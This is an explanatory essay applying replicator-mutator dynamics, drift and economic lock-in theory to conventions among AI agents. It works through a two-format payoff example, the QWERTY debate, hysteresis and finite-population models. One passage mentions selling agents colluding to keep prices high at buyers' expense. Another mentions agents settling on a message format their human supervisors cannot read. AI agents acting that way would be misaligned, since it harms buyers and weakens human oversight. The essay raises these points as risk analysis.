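# Lock-in of inferior conventions among AI agents: what selection, asymmetric mutation and drift predict

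## Conventions, payoffs and the question of lock-in

Lock-in is the persistence of a shared behaviour or standard because each party does best by going along with the rest, even when all of them would do better under another. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why markets keep some technologies and drop others. It applies equally to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks for people and increasingly deal with one another. These agents need shared conventions, such as a way to phrase requests or signal that a job is finished. Conventions can arise without anyone designing them, and a population of agents can settle on a poor one.

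Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread according to their payoffs. Replicator-mutator theory, one branch of it, adds changes in behaviour that are unrelated to payoffs, and gives fairly definite answers about when a poor habit is stable and what can end it. Several of its terms are used more loosely in ordinary talk about AI, so they need defining first.

### What makes a behaviour a convention

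Suppose a thousand software agents, working for different owners, pass jobs to one another, and each must write its messages in one of two formats. A format is of little use to an agent whose partners cannot read it, so each agent does best to use the same format as the others. Once nearly all of them use one format, none has a reason to change alone.

The philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 account of social convention on situations of this sort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), he defined a convention as a regularity of behaviour in a recurring situation that meets several conditions. Everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Everyone also prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do. To capture the arbitrariness of conventions,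 the definition also requires an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, that people would have preferred in the same way if the others had been following it. Finally, these conditions must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, knows that the others know it, and so on.

The preference for general conformity is the demanding part of Lewis's definition. A Nash equilibrium, the usual notion of a solution in game theory, requires only that nobody can gain by changing his own behaviour while the others keep theirs. Lewis also required that nobody would wish anyone else to deviate, and an outcome that meets both conditions is a coordination equilibrium. The stag hunt, a game that goes back to Rousseau, shows the difference. Two hunters who both go after the stag get 2 each, a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing, and a hunter of hares gets 1 whatever his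 companion does. If both hunt hares, neither can do better by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the philosopher Seumas Miller argued that hare hunting is not a possible convention on Lewis's definition, because a hare hunter does not care what the other man hunts.

For a population of programs, it is best to drop the mental clauses from the definition of a convention. A message-passing agent probably does not know what other agents know about its format, and the payoff calculations do not depend on such knowledge. (Some philosophers reject the common-knowledge clause for people too.) A convention among agents is then a behaviour that gives an agent the highest payoff when most others also follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Robert Sugden similarly treats a convention as a pattern that can resist invasion by deviants once it is established.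 The payoff to such a behaviour is frequency-dependent, meaning that it changes with the share of the population using each behaviour.

### A numerical example

Let format A be compact and structured, and format B plain prose. Two agents that both use A exchange everything they need and earn 4 each. Two that both use B complete the task with more effort and earn 3 each. If one agent uses A and its partner uses B, the agent using A receives nothing it can use and earns 0, while its partner manages by a slower method and earns 2.

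| An agent's own format | Payoff if the partner uses A | Payoff if the partner uses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 |

Both formats are conventions, and both meet Lewis's stricter condition, since an agent using B earns more when its partner also uses B. The stag hunt differs because a hare hunter earns the same whatever its partner hunts.

Let x be the share of the population that uses A, and let agents meet at random. An A-agent earns 4x on average, and a B-agent earns 2x + 3(1 − x) = 3 − x. The two are equal at x = 0.6, the tipping share, and A earns more only above it. If 550 of the thousand agents use A, an A-agent averages 2.2 and a B-agent averages 2.45, so an agent that follows its own earnings will switch to B even though most agents use A.

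Game theorists call A payoff-dominant because it gives the higher payoff when everyone follows it. They call B risk-dominant because it does better when half the population follows each convention (at x = 0.5, A earns 2 and B earns 2.5). An agent with no idea which convention its next partner will use is therefore better off picking B. Lone mistakes show the same asymmetry, since an agent loses 3 by using A among B-users but only 2 by using B among A-users.

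B is an inferior convention, meaning that it is stable but gives the agents a lower payoff than they would get if all adopted A. It is hard to displace largely because a B-agent still gets 2 from a mismatch. If a B-agent got nothing from a mismatch, the tipping share would fall to 3/7, or about 0.43, and A would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. The safe fallback looks like a virtue in any single agent, but it makes the better format harder for the group to reach.

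The average payoff across all agents also falls before it rises as a population switches from B to A. It is 3 when everyone uses B, drops to 2.2 by the time 40 percent have switched, and does not return to 3 until 80 percent have switched.

### Selection, mutation and drift

Selection is the spread of behaviours that earn higher payoffs. Among AI agents, it can work by copying, as when users adopt prompts and settings that have worked well for someone else. It can also work by retraining, if a developer trains the next version of a model on records of successful exchanges, or by replacement, if a firm drops an agent that keeps failing. The payoff in each case is whatever score guides these choices, such as finished jobs, user ratings or money saved. Selection may be weak. In the running example, its strength s is 0.01, so one extra unit of payoff raises the rate at which others adopt a behaviour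 by about 1 percent.

Mutation covers every change of behaviour that payoff does not cause. Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent that normally writes in A may occasionally produce B. A vendor's update may alter a default, or an engineer may rewrite a prompt for an unrelated reason. Agents switch from A to B at rate u and from B to A at rate v through mutation. These rates need not be equal. A structured format is easy to get wrong, and an agent that fails to produce valid A might fall back on prose, whereas prose will seldom turn into valid A by accident. In that case u exceeds v, and the asymmetry pushes the population towards the convention with the lower payoff. The replicator-mutator equation combines selection and mutation for a very large population.

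Drift is random change in the shares that occurs because the population is finite. (Writers on AI safety often use the word differently, to mean gradual change in a model's values.) Suppose 600 of the 1,000 agents in the example use A, and every agent then copies the format of one agent picked at random, regardless of payoff. The expected share of A is still 0.6, but the typical deviation from it is about 1.5 percentage points, or about 15 agents.

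Drift depends on the number of agents that choose independently, which may be far smaller than the number running. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that software agents are easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. If the thousand agents were really ten sets of a hundred identical copies, with each set always making the same choice, the typical deviation would be about 15 points instead of 1.5.

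### Where the idea of lock-in comes from

The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars are introduced all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first, some drive on the left and others on the right. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the other drivers switch to it, and eventually everyone drives on that side. The winning side need not be the better one, and a small incentive to individual drivers will not make them switch.

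His formal model has two types of buyer, in equal numbers, who arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Each type has a natural favourite, but each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. In the version that the economic historian Douglas Puffert works through in *Path Dependence*, a buyer's favourite starts out worth 2 units more to them than the other technology, and every ten earlier adoptions add 1 unit to a technology's value. Once one technology leads by more than twenty adoptions, both types choose it, and its lead can only grow. Which technology gains that lead depends on which buyers happen to arrive early.

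That model does not make the winner a bad choice for everyone, because each type of adopter prefers a different technology. Arthur (1989) supports the stronger claim with another table of payoffs in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. One technology has a payoff of 10 for its first adopter, rising by 1 with every ten adoptions. Its rival's payoff starts at 4 and rises by 3. The two are equal at thirty adoptions, and at a hundred the rival's payoff is 34 against 20. But the first buyer compares 10 with 4 and chooses the first technology, as does every later buyer, so nobody adopts the rival. This happens without any element of chance, because each buyer considers only the current payoff.

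*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the famous example of lock-in, the typewriter keyboard. In the economic historian Paul David's account, the Milwaukee printer Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter by trial and error to stop its typebars from clashing, and Remington's mechanics nearly completed the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had at most a little over 5,000 of these machines, and rival designs without typebars didn't need the arrangement. Touch typing decided the matter. It appeared late in that decade and was a method for Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that offices had. Changing a machine was also becoming cheaper while retraining a typist was becoming more expensive, so the makers adapted to the typists. By the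 middle of the 1890s, the industry was locked in to what David called "the wrong system". His evidence that it was wrong included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the layout August Dvorak had patented in 1932 supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

### The objection, and what a claim of lock-in has to show

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the typing experiments and found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. Dvorak himself, then a lieutenant commander, had supervised the Navy study, which Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, judged "transparently rigged". The ergonomic studies they preferred put the Dvorak layout's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. Puffert cites a higher estimate, about 10 percent, from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, but accepts that switching would cost more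 than it gained. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, went further and argued that QWERTY-family keyboards were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. QWERTY may be a modestly inferior convention, but it is a poor example of a costly error.

Liebowitz and Margolis also make a theoretical objection that applies beyond keyboards. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes dependence on the past that does no harm, choices that look bad only in hindsight, and failures to take a better option that was known and feasible. They considered only the last a market failure, and thought it rare. Buyers who knew all of Arthur's second table and expected a hundred adoptions would pick the technology with the payoff of 34. If someone owned that technology, the owner could subsidise early buyers and recover the money from later ones.

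Part of this dispute is about what "lock-in" means. Puffert explains that David and Arthur use it for a stable equilibrium that nobody can remedy, even if it is inefficient. Their critics use it for being stuck with something worse when a better alternative is known and cheap to switch to. David replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997) that the critics' classification was of limited use for studying history and misleading about policy.

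The small coal wagon of British railways is a better case for the defenders. The historian Scott, whose research Puffert summarises, estimated that larger, railway-owned wagons would have saved about 56 percent of operating costs, with a return to society of about 24 percent. Yet the small wagons ran until the state nationalised both railways and collieries after the Second World War. Ownership was scattered, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. However, Liebowitz and Margolis were persuaded by an earlier study by Van Vleck, which held that the small wagons suited British conditions. Scott also did not work out what changing the ownership rules sooner would have cost.

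Anyone who claims that AI agents are locked in to an inferior convention takes on the same burden of proof. They need a measurement of the alternative's payoff when everyone uses it, preferably made by someone other than its inventor. They also need evidence that an agent loses by switching alone, since otherwise the population may just be slow to learn. Showing that it is a mistake to keep the inferior convention also requires counting what agents lose in the switch. In the running example, each agent gains 1 unit per exchange if everyone moves from B to A. If converting takes 50 units from each agent, they recover the loss after 50 exchanges, and the conversion is a waste if the format becomes obsolete before then.

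A single operator may control many agents, which puts it in a position similar to the owner's in the critics' argument and could let it organise the move to A. Suppose one operator runs 650 of the thousand agents and switches them all to A together. Their average payoff drops at first from 3 to 2.6. But the remaining B-agents now earn only 2.35, so they have reason to follow, and once they do, the operator gets 4 per agent. With 500 agents the same switch fails, because A is still below its tipping share. Foresight and ownership can therefore undo an inferior convention, to an extent that depends on how concentrated control is. Arthur's buyers also kept whatever they had chosen for good, whereas agents can revise their behaviour repeatedly, so the permanence of his lock-in does not automatically apply to them.

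### Inferior conventions, social dilemmas and harm to people

People also use the term "lock-in" for social dilemmas, which need a different remedy. If a B-agent in the example earned 5 instead of 2 from a partner that uses A, perhaps because it could exploit the partner's openness, B would average 3 + 2x against 4x for A and be ahead at every share. Everyone would still end up with 3 when all could have had 4, but this would be a social dilemma of the prisoner's dilemma type, with universal B as its only equilibrium. Universal B would not be a coordination equilibrium, since each B-agent would prefer its partners to use A. Moving the whole population to A would not last, because every agent would gain by switching back. The remedy has to change the payoffs or let agents that meet repeatedly reward and punish one another. With an inferior convention, it is enough to push the population past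 the tipping share, because selection then favors A.

A convention can also serve the agents very well while harming people. The payoffs in the table measure only the agents' success, or a score that stands in for it, and leave out everyone else. Selling agents that all keep prices high might each earn more than by competing, at the buyers' expense. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of failure collusion, meaning unwanted cooperation in settings such as markets. They distinguish it from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and from miscoordination, in which agents fail to cooperate despite sharing a goal. An inferior convention is closest to miscoordination but fits the label imperfectly, because the agents do coordinate, but on the option with the lower payoff.

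The compact format could harm people if human supervisors could not read it. Universal A would still give the agents a payoff of 4 and still be payoff-dominant, but the supervisors might much prefer that the population stay with plain prose. B is inferior only by the agents' payoffs, and whether people should want to replace it is a separate question.

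## Two stable conventions in a very large population, and how mutation removes one

In the running example, a population in which every agent uses B stays that way because an agent that switches to A alone earns less. But agents make mistakes and experiment, so a convention lasts only if selection corrects these departures as fast as they occur. In a very large population, random fluctuations average out, and a single equation for x, the share of agents using A, shows which conventions last.

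### Selection alone

Suppose that agents now and then copy another agent picked at random, and that they copy one with payoff f at the rate 1 + sf. Let the unit of time be the interval in which an average agent has about one occasion to copy. A B-agent can take up A only by coming across an A-agent, which happens at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), and switches in the other direction depend on the same product. The two flows therefore differ only through the payoffs, and the net change is

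dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 + s f_A) − (1 + s f_B)] = s x(1 − x)(f_A − f_B).

This is the replicator equation for two behaviours. Biologists read it as a description of breeding, but Kauhanen (2020), in *Replicator–mutator dynamics of linguistic convergence and divergence*, points out that it also follows from imitation, as the limit of a random process in which players copy one another according to payoff. In the running example f_A is 4x and f_B is 3 − x, so

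dx/dt = s x(1 − x)(5x − 3).

The right-hand side is zero at x = 0, x = 0.6 and x = 1. Between 0 and 0.6 it is negative, so the population moves towards universal B. Between 0.6 and 1 it is positive, so the population moves towards universal A. Both conventions are therefore stable. The tipping share of 0.6 is an unstable equilibrium, where a population would stay only if nothing disturbed it. All shares below 0.6 are in the basin of attraction of B, and all shares above 0.6 are in that of A.

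The share of agents using each convention changes slowly when s is 0.01. When 700 of 1,000 agents use A, A gains about one user per unit of time. A few A-users in a population of B-users halve in number about every 23 units of time, and a few B-users among A-users do so about every 35.

In this equation, if nobody uses A, x stays at zero however good A is, because there is no A-user to copy. Selection alone cannot explain how a behaviour first appears or how faulty transmission affects it, so Kauhanen adds a mutation term.

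### The replicator-mutator equation

For any number of behaviours, the standard form is

dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j f_j Q_ji − x_i φ.

Here x_i is the share of behaviour i, f_i is its payoff (fitness in biology), and φ is the average payoff in the population. The entry Q_ji in the mutation table Q is the probability that a copy of behaviour j comes out as behaviour i, so each row adds up to 1. The sum counts all new copies of i, including faulty copies of other behaviours, and the last term keeps the shares adding up to 1. Komarova (2004), in *Replicator–mutator equation, universality property and population dynamics of learning*, notes that two older equations are special cases. The replicator–mutator equation becomes the replicator equation when copying is perfect, and the quasispecies equation, which chemists use for self-copying molecules, when payoffs do not depend on the shares.

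With two behaviours and weak selection, a simpler form is enough:

dx/dt = s x(1 − x)(5x − 3) − u x + v(1 − x).

The first term is selection, as before. The second is the loss of A-agents that turn to B at rate u, and the third is the gain from B-agents that turn to A at rate v. Arnoldt, Timme and Grosskinsky (2012), in *Frequency-dependent fitness induces multistability in coevolutionary dynamics*, divide the mutation terms into two parts. If m is the average of u and v, and d is half of u − v, the mutation terms add up to m(1 − 2x) − d. The first part, m(1 − 2x), pushes the population towards an even split. The second, −d, pushes in one direction with equal strength at every share, and vanishes when the rates are equal.

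A little mutation moves the equilibria but removes none of them. If both rates are 0.0005, the stable states lie at 1.7 and 97.4 percent A instead of 0 and 100. From here on, "the B state" and "the A state" mean these stable mixtures, in which one convention predominates. The tipping share stays at 60 percent, but the unstable point moves from 60 to about 61 percent, because just above the tipping share A's payoff advantage is too small to make up for the agents that A loses through mutation.

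### How much bias each convention can withstand

Take first the case in which all mutation favours A, so that u = 0. The equation factorises into

dx/dt = (1 − x)[s x(5x − 3) + v(1)],

and apart from universal A the population can rest only where 5x² − 3x + v/s = 0. The solutions are x = (3 ± √(9 − 20v/s))/10. The smaller one is the B state and the larger one the unstable point. As v grows they approach each other, and they meet at x = 0.3 when v/s = 9/20. If v exceeds 0.45s there is no solution, and every population ends at universal A. With s = 0.01, the inferior convention disappears once more than 4.5 in every thousand B-agents turn to A per unit of time.

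If instead all mutation favours B, then v = 0 and

dx/dt = x[s(1 − x)(5x − 3) − u].

The product (1 − x)(5x − 3) is largest at x = 0.8, where it equals 0.2. Selection can therefore maintain the A state only while u is at most 0.2s, or 2 in every thousand A-agents per unit of time. The better convention can withstand less than half as much adverse bias as the inferior one.

Even below the threshold, mutation bias shrinks the basin of attraction of the convention it works against. At u = 0.0015 the A state still exists, but the unstable point has risen from 60 to 70 percent A-agents. If an operator moved 650 of the 1,000 agents to A and then left them to copy and err like the others, the population would return to B, even though A-agents earn more than B-agents at that share.

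### Undirected mutation removes the better convention

One might expect mutation without a bias to treat the conventions alike, or to help a population find the better one. It does neither here. When u = v, the population rests where

u/s = x(1 − x)(5x − 3)/(2x − 1).

For shares above 0.6, the right-hand side has a maximum of 9/32, or about 0.28, at x = 0.75. Once the common rate exceeds 0.28s, no state with a majority of A-users remains.

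| Mutation rate in each direction | A-users in the B state | A-users at the unstable point | A-users in the A state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.1s | 3.4% | 62.0% | 94.5% |
| 0.2s | 7.0% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.28s | 10.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| 0.30s | 10.7% | none | none |

The B state survives any amount of undirected mutation. At an even split, equal mutation rates cancel, so only selection acts, and it favours B because B is risk-dominant. At x = 0, where every agent uses B, only mutation acts, and it raises x. Selection and mutation must balance somewhere between 0 and 50 percent, so there is always a stable state in which most agents use B. Very frequent mutation moves this state towards an even split, where the agents mostly fail to coordinate.

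Risk dominance therefore determines which convention equal mutation removes. If a B-agent earned nothing from a mismatch, A would be risk-dominant, and equal mutation at a rate of about 0.48s would remove the inferior convention instead. In the original example, an operator that tries to break a poor habit by making all its agents more experimental can destroy the better convention where it exists and leave the worse one.

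The three thresholds lie on one curve. Two resting points merge where both the right-hand side of the equation and its slope are zero, and solving these two conditions gives

u = s(1 − x)²(10x − 3) and v = 2s x²(4 − 5x),

where x, between 0.3 and 0.8, is the share at which the merger happens. The end points give the two one-sided thresholds, and x = 0.75 gives the one for equal rates. There is also an upper limit on the total. If u + v exceeds about 1.27s, the slope is negative everywhere and only one stable state can exist, whatever the bias. Below that limit, both conventions can survive fairly heavy mutation only if it leans towards A, with v roughly one and a half times u.

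All these figures are multiples of s because only the ratio of mutation to selection matters. If agents respond ten times as strongly to payoff, both conventions can withstand an error rate ten times as high. If agents hardly respond to payoff, errors too rare to notice can remove a convention.

### Mutation at reproduction and mutation at any time

The general equation and the two-behaviour one differ slightly in when mutation happens. In the general form, an agent changes behaviour only while someone is copying it, so a behaviour that spreads faster also produces more faulty copies. In the simpler form, any agent may change at any time. Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The stabilisation of equilibria in evolutionary game dynamics through mutation*, show how the general form leads to the simpler one. They add a large background payoff to every behaviour, so that differences in payoff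 hardly affect the rate of copying, and make mutation rarer in the same proportion. In the limit, the mutation terms no longer contain the payoffs. According to *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024), the continuous-time version with separate mutation terms is also called the Crow-Kimura equation. The paper adds that the order of selection and mutation matters only when time advances in steps.

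For the running example the choice is harmless. If u and v are probabilities of error per copy, the equation becomes

dx/dt = s x(1 − x)(5x − 3) − u x(1 + 4s x) + v(1 − x)(1 + s(3 − x)).

With s = 0.01, all three thresholds fall by about 3 percent. The two one-sided thresholds fall from 0.0045 to 0.0044 and from 0.0020 to 0.0019, and the equal-rates threshold falls from 0.0028 to 0.0027.

Under strong selection, the timing of mutation can decide which convention disappears first. *Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation* (DeVille and Galiardi, 2018) uses payoffs as rates of reproduction and gives each offspring a probability μ of being the other type. In its first example, the payoffs are 4 for A against A, 1 for A against B, 3 for B against A and 2 for B against B. The two types earn the same at an even split, so neither is risk-dominant, although universal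 A gives twice the payoff of universal B. The even split is therefore a resting point at every value of μ, but it is unstable while mutation is rare. As μ rises, A's share in the state it dominates falls until that state meets the even split at μ = 1/12 (about 0.083), after which the even split is stable. The state dominated by B lasts slightly longer, until μ is about 0.086.

The better convention disappears first in this example only because mutation happens at reproduction. A-users earn more, so they have more births and hence more mutants. The payoff difference, 2x − 1, is symmetric between A and B, so if mutation could happen at any time, the two states would reach the even split together.

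DeVille and Galiardi's second example has payoffs 4, 2, 1 and 4 in the same order. The payoff is now the same whether everyone uses A or everyone uses B, but A does better when the population is evenly split. In simulations with 2,000 individuals, they saw one of the two mixtures disappear suddenly and the other take over, whereas in the first example the mixtures seemed to merge smoothly. Solving their equation for the second example shows that the mixture dominated by B disappears at μ ≈ 0.078, when about 27 percent of the population uses A. The population then moves to the other mixture, in which about 88 percent use A.

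A stable state normally disappears suddenly as mutation increases. A smooth merger requires a resting point that stays fixed as mutation increases, which happens only if mutation alone would bring the population exactly to the tipping share. In the running example, v must be exactly 1.5 times u, so that mutation alone would bring the population to 60 percent A. The A state would then slide down to 60 percent and stay there. If the ratio is even slightly different, the sudden jump returns. Operators therefore can't count on a gradual decline from one convention to the other as errors become more common.

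### Hysteresis

Suppose all agents use A and a software update makes the structured format fail more often, so that u rises while v stays at zero. The share of A falls gradually to 80 percent as u approaches 0.002. Above that value, the A state no longer exists and the whole population moves to B. If engineers then repair the fault and u returns to zero, the population stays at B, because universal B is also stable without mutation. This dependence on past conditions is called hysteresis. A returns only if something raises its share above 60 percent again, such as a bias in the other direction with v above 0.0045.

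At 80 percent A the agents earn 3 on average, the same as under universal B, so their average payoff dips during the collapse from A to B and then returns to where it was just before. The loss appears after the repair, when they still earn 3 although universal A would again earn them 4. Someone who watched only the average payoff could easily conclude that the update had done its damage early and that the change of format was harmless.

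The operator has time to act, especially if u only just exceeds the threshold. At u = 0.0021, the population takes about 1,500 units of time to fall from universal A to 60 percent A, because selection almost balances mutation near 80 percent. At u = 0.004, the same fall takes about 200 units. If the operator makes a repair before A's share drops below 60 percent, the population recovers on its own. Mutation can also be used to replace an inferior convention. A bias toward A of v = 0.005 takes a population from universal B past 60 percent A in about 740 units, after which the operator can remove the bias and selection completes the shift to A.

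Unbiased experimentation has similar lasting effects. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) studied two agents that learn from their rewards but also explore, sometimes trying actions that look worse. The formula for exploration differs from the one for mutation, but it also pushes choices towards an even split. One of their games is a stag hunt with payoffs 3, 0, 2 and 1.5, in the order of the running example. At every share, the payoff difference between the two actions is half that in the running example, so the tipping share is also 0.6. The agents began near the better outcome, increased their exploration and then reduced it to zero. They ended at the risk-dominant outcome and stayed there. Enough exploration by one agent has this effect, whatever the other does.

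In a second game, the risk-dominant outcome was also the payoff-dominant one, and a burst of exploration led the learners to it from any starting point. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that the gain or loss from such a burst can be arbitrarily large, depending on the game. In games where the two agents prefer different outcomes, the result may depend on when and how strongly each explores. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) gives a numerical example in which the two agents receive rewards of 10 and 2 at one outcome and 5 and 4 at the other. The system starts near the second outcome. One agent's exploration is raised until only one equilibrium remains, then lowered to its original value, and the system ends at a different equilibrium from the one where it began.

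*Markovian Switching of Mutation Rates in Evolutionary Network Dynamics* (Vlasic, 2020) models a mutation rate that jumps at random between a low value with two stable states and a high value with one. Unless the two types are exactly symmetric, the single high-rate state lies in the basin of attraction of one of the two low-rate states. A long enough period of heavy mutation moves the population into that basin, and the next period of low mutation keeps it there. Vlasic found that most starting shares end up favouring the same type, including some at which the other type had the majority. For agents whose error rate jumps with each software release, the periods with the most errors may therefore affect which convention prevails more than the average error rate does.

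### Many possible conventions

Real agents rarely choose between just two formats. The best-studied model with many options comes from research on language. In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Grammar Acquisition*, Komarova, Niyogi and Nowak (2001) modelled a population in which each person uses one of n grammars and any two grammars share a fraction a of their sentences. People who communicate better have more children. A child learns its parent's grammar with probability q, and otherwise learns one of the other grammars, each with equal probability.

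If children learn accurately enough, the population settles on one of the n grammars, and it can be any of them. Otherwise, the only stable state is a mixture in which every grammar is equally common. Komarova and colleagues call the minimum accuracy for one-grammar states the coherence threshold. If only communication affects fitness and n is large, the highest error rate that still allows a common grammar is (1 − √a)/(1 + √a), or about 17 percent when grammars share half their sentences (a = 1/2). At that point the leading grammar has only 41 percent of the speakers, and the chance that one person understands another's sentence jumps from 50 to 59 percent. With only two grammars, the limit is lower, at (1 − a)/4 or 12.5 percent, because all errors then benefit the single rival.

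The even mixture remains stable past the coherence threshold. With 100 grammars that share half their sentences, it stays stable until errors fall to about 1 percent. Between 1 and 17 percent, a population can either have a common grammar or remain stuck with none, although almost any common grammar would be an improvement. This range is much narrower when there are few grammars. In *Bifurcation Analysis of the Fully Symmetric Language Dynamical Equation*, Mitchener (2002) analyzed three such grammars and proved that every population eventually settles at a resting point. At an accuracy of 85 percent, the mixture is the only stable state. At 85.75 percent it coexists with three stable one-grammar states, and at 90 percent only those three are stable.

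Having more options does not in itself make a convention harder to maintain. Komarova (2004) proved that, for typical random overlaps between grammars, the threshold does not depend on the number of grammars once that number is large. Tavares, Telo da Gama and Nunes (2007), in *Coherence thresholds in models of language change and evolution*, found that the threshold also changes little with the network of contacts, though this is not true of some closely related models. But more options may well increase the error rate itself, by an amount that depends on how agents learn. Komarova, Niyogi and Nowak compared two kinds of learner. The first remembers only its current guess and picks a new one at random whenever a sentence does not fit. The second remembers every sentence and decides at the end. For 1,000 grammars that share half their sentences, their formulas imply that the first learner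 needs about 3,500 sample sentences and the second roughly 10.

All grammars in the symmetric model are equally good, so none of its one-grammar states is inferior. When Komarova and colleagues simulated 20 grammars with random overlaps, they could identify 17 stable one-grammar states, which differed in how well people understood one another. The starting mixture determined which one the population reached. More of these states became stable as the children heard more sentences. More accurate learning therefore helps a population to have a convention, but it also stabilises worse conventions that frequent errors would have broken up.

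Duong and Han (2019) show in *On equilibrium properties of the replicator-mutator equation in deterministic and random games* that, with two behaviours and pairwise encounters, the resting points solve a cubic equation, so there are at most three, and at most two are stable. This limit assumes that payoffs change linearly with the behaviours' shares. Arnoldt and colleagues instead let payoffs rise with a behaviour's share at first, through cooperation, and then fall, through competition for resources. They found a further stable mixture at about 20 percent A.

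Duong and Han also drew payoffs at random and found that games with mutation have more internal resting points on average than games without it, with the highest number when mutation is rare. They take this to mean that mutation increases diversity of behaviour, but much of the increase may come from how resting points are counted. Without mutation, universal A and universal B lie at the ends of the scale, so they do not count as internal, and the running example has one internal resting point, at 60 percent. Even very rare mutation in both directions moves the two conventions just inside the scale and raises the count to three, although the population can still settle only on the same two conventions.

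## Where a finite population spends its time

The replicator-mutator equation leaves out chance, so it predicts that a very large population starting in the basin of attraction of B will stay in the B state permanently. In a population of 1,000 agents, chance will eventually move the share of A across the tipping share, and later move it back. Both states are therefore only metastable. The stationary distribution gives the fraction of time the population spends at each share of A in the very long run, and it does not depend on where the population started.

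### The Moran process

The usual model of a finite population is the Moran process. Suppose k of the N agents use A. Each agent produces copies at a rate equal to its fitness, which is 1 plus s times its payoff. A copy of an A-agent uses B with probability u, and a copy of a B-agent uses A with probability v. After each copying, one of the N + 1 agents disappears at random, so the population returns to size N.

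The number of A-agents goes up by one when the new agent uses A and the departing one uses B, and it goes down by one in the opposite case. Arnoldt and colleagues write the rates of these two events as

r⁺(k) = [(1 − u) k f_A + v(N − k) f_B] · (N − k)/(N + 1)

r⁻(k) = [(1 − v)(N − k) f_B + u k f_A] · k/(N + 1),

where f_A and f_B now stand for fitness. Among software agents, this could be an operator that sets up each new agent with the settings of an existing one and retires another at random. Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation*, point out that the process, like the replicator equation, can also be read as imitation. One agent at a time reconsiders, picks each behaviour with a probability proportional to the total payoff of the agents using it, and occasionally makes a mistake. Popular behaviours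 therefore have an advantage even when they pay badly.

Over short periods, chance matters far more than selection in the running example. With 550 A-agents and no mutation, A gains an agent about 252.7 times per unit of time and loses one about 253.3 times. Selection therefore removes about 0.6 A-agents per unit of time, while the random steps typically add up to a change of about 22 in either direction. Selection prevails over longer periods only because its small effect always pushes the same way, while the random steps largely cancel.

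### The stationary distribution

Since k changes by one at a time, the population must in the long run step from k to k + 1 as often as it steps back. If p(k) is the fraction of time with k A-agents, then

p(k) r⁺(k) = p(k + 1) r⁻(k + 1).

Multiplying these ratios together, starting from k = 0, gives the exact stationary distribution. The resulting product is hard to interpret, so Arnoldt and colleagues replace it with an approximation for large N and weak selection. They treat the share x = k/N as continuous and follow its probability density ρ. For the running example, with time measured in units of N, their equation is

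∂ρ/∂t = −∂/∂x {N[s x(1 − x)(5x − 3) − u x + v(1 − x)] ρ} + ∂²/∂x² [x(1 − x) ρ].

The expression in square brackets in the first term is the right-hand side of the replicator-mutator equation. The second term is new and describes drift, which is strongest at an even split and vanishes when everyone uses the same convention. (Physicists call the first term "drift" and the second "diffusion", a frequent source of confusion.)

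The density stops changing when the two terms balance at every share. Let m again be the average of u and v, and d half of u − v. The solution is then a product of four factors and a constant C:

ρ(x) = C · [x(1 − x)]^(−1) · [x(1 − x)]^(Nm) · [x/(1 − x)]^(−Nd) · exp(N∫(f_A − f_B) dx).

The first factor comes from drift and grows without limit at both ends, because a population that drifts to a uniform state has no variety left and cannot leave that state by drift alone. The second comes from the average mutation rate and favours mixtures. The third comes from the asymmetry of mutation and raises the density at one end while lowering it at the other. The last factor contains all the effects of payoff.

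Collecting the powers of x and 1 − x gives a simpler form. For the running example it is

ρ(x) = C · x^(Nv − 1) · (1 − x)^(Nu − 1) · exp[Ns(2.5x² − 3x)].

With N = 1,000 and s = 0.01, Ns is 10. The selection factor is 1 at universal B, about 0.0001 at the tipping share and about 0.007 at universal A. The population rarely visits shares around 60 percent, and under selection alone it would spend far more time near B than near A.

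### When drift holds the population at one convention

Near universal B, the density behaves like x^(Nv − 1). If Nv is below 1, the density is highest at x = 0. If Nv is above 1, the density falls to zero there and any peak lies at a mixture. By the same argument, the density is highest at universal A when Nu is below 1. Of the two mutation rates, only the one that introduces the absent convention matters at each end.

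The dividing line is Nv = 1 because a population with no A-agents gains one at a rate of about Nv, while a population with a single A-agent loses it at a rate of about 1. By the step-by-step balance, the population spends about Nv times as long with one A-agent as with none. When Nv is below 1, new A-agents appear too rarely to keep A present. With 1,000 agents, drift holds the population at universal B if v is below 0.001.

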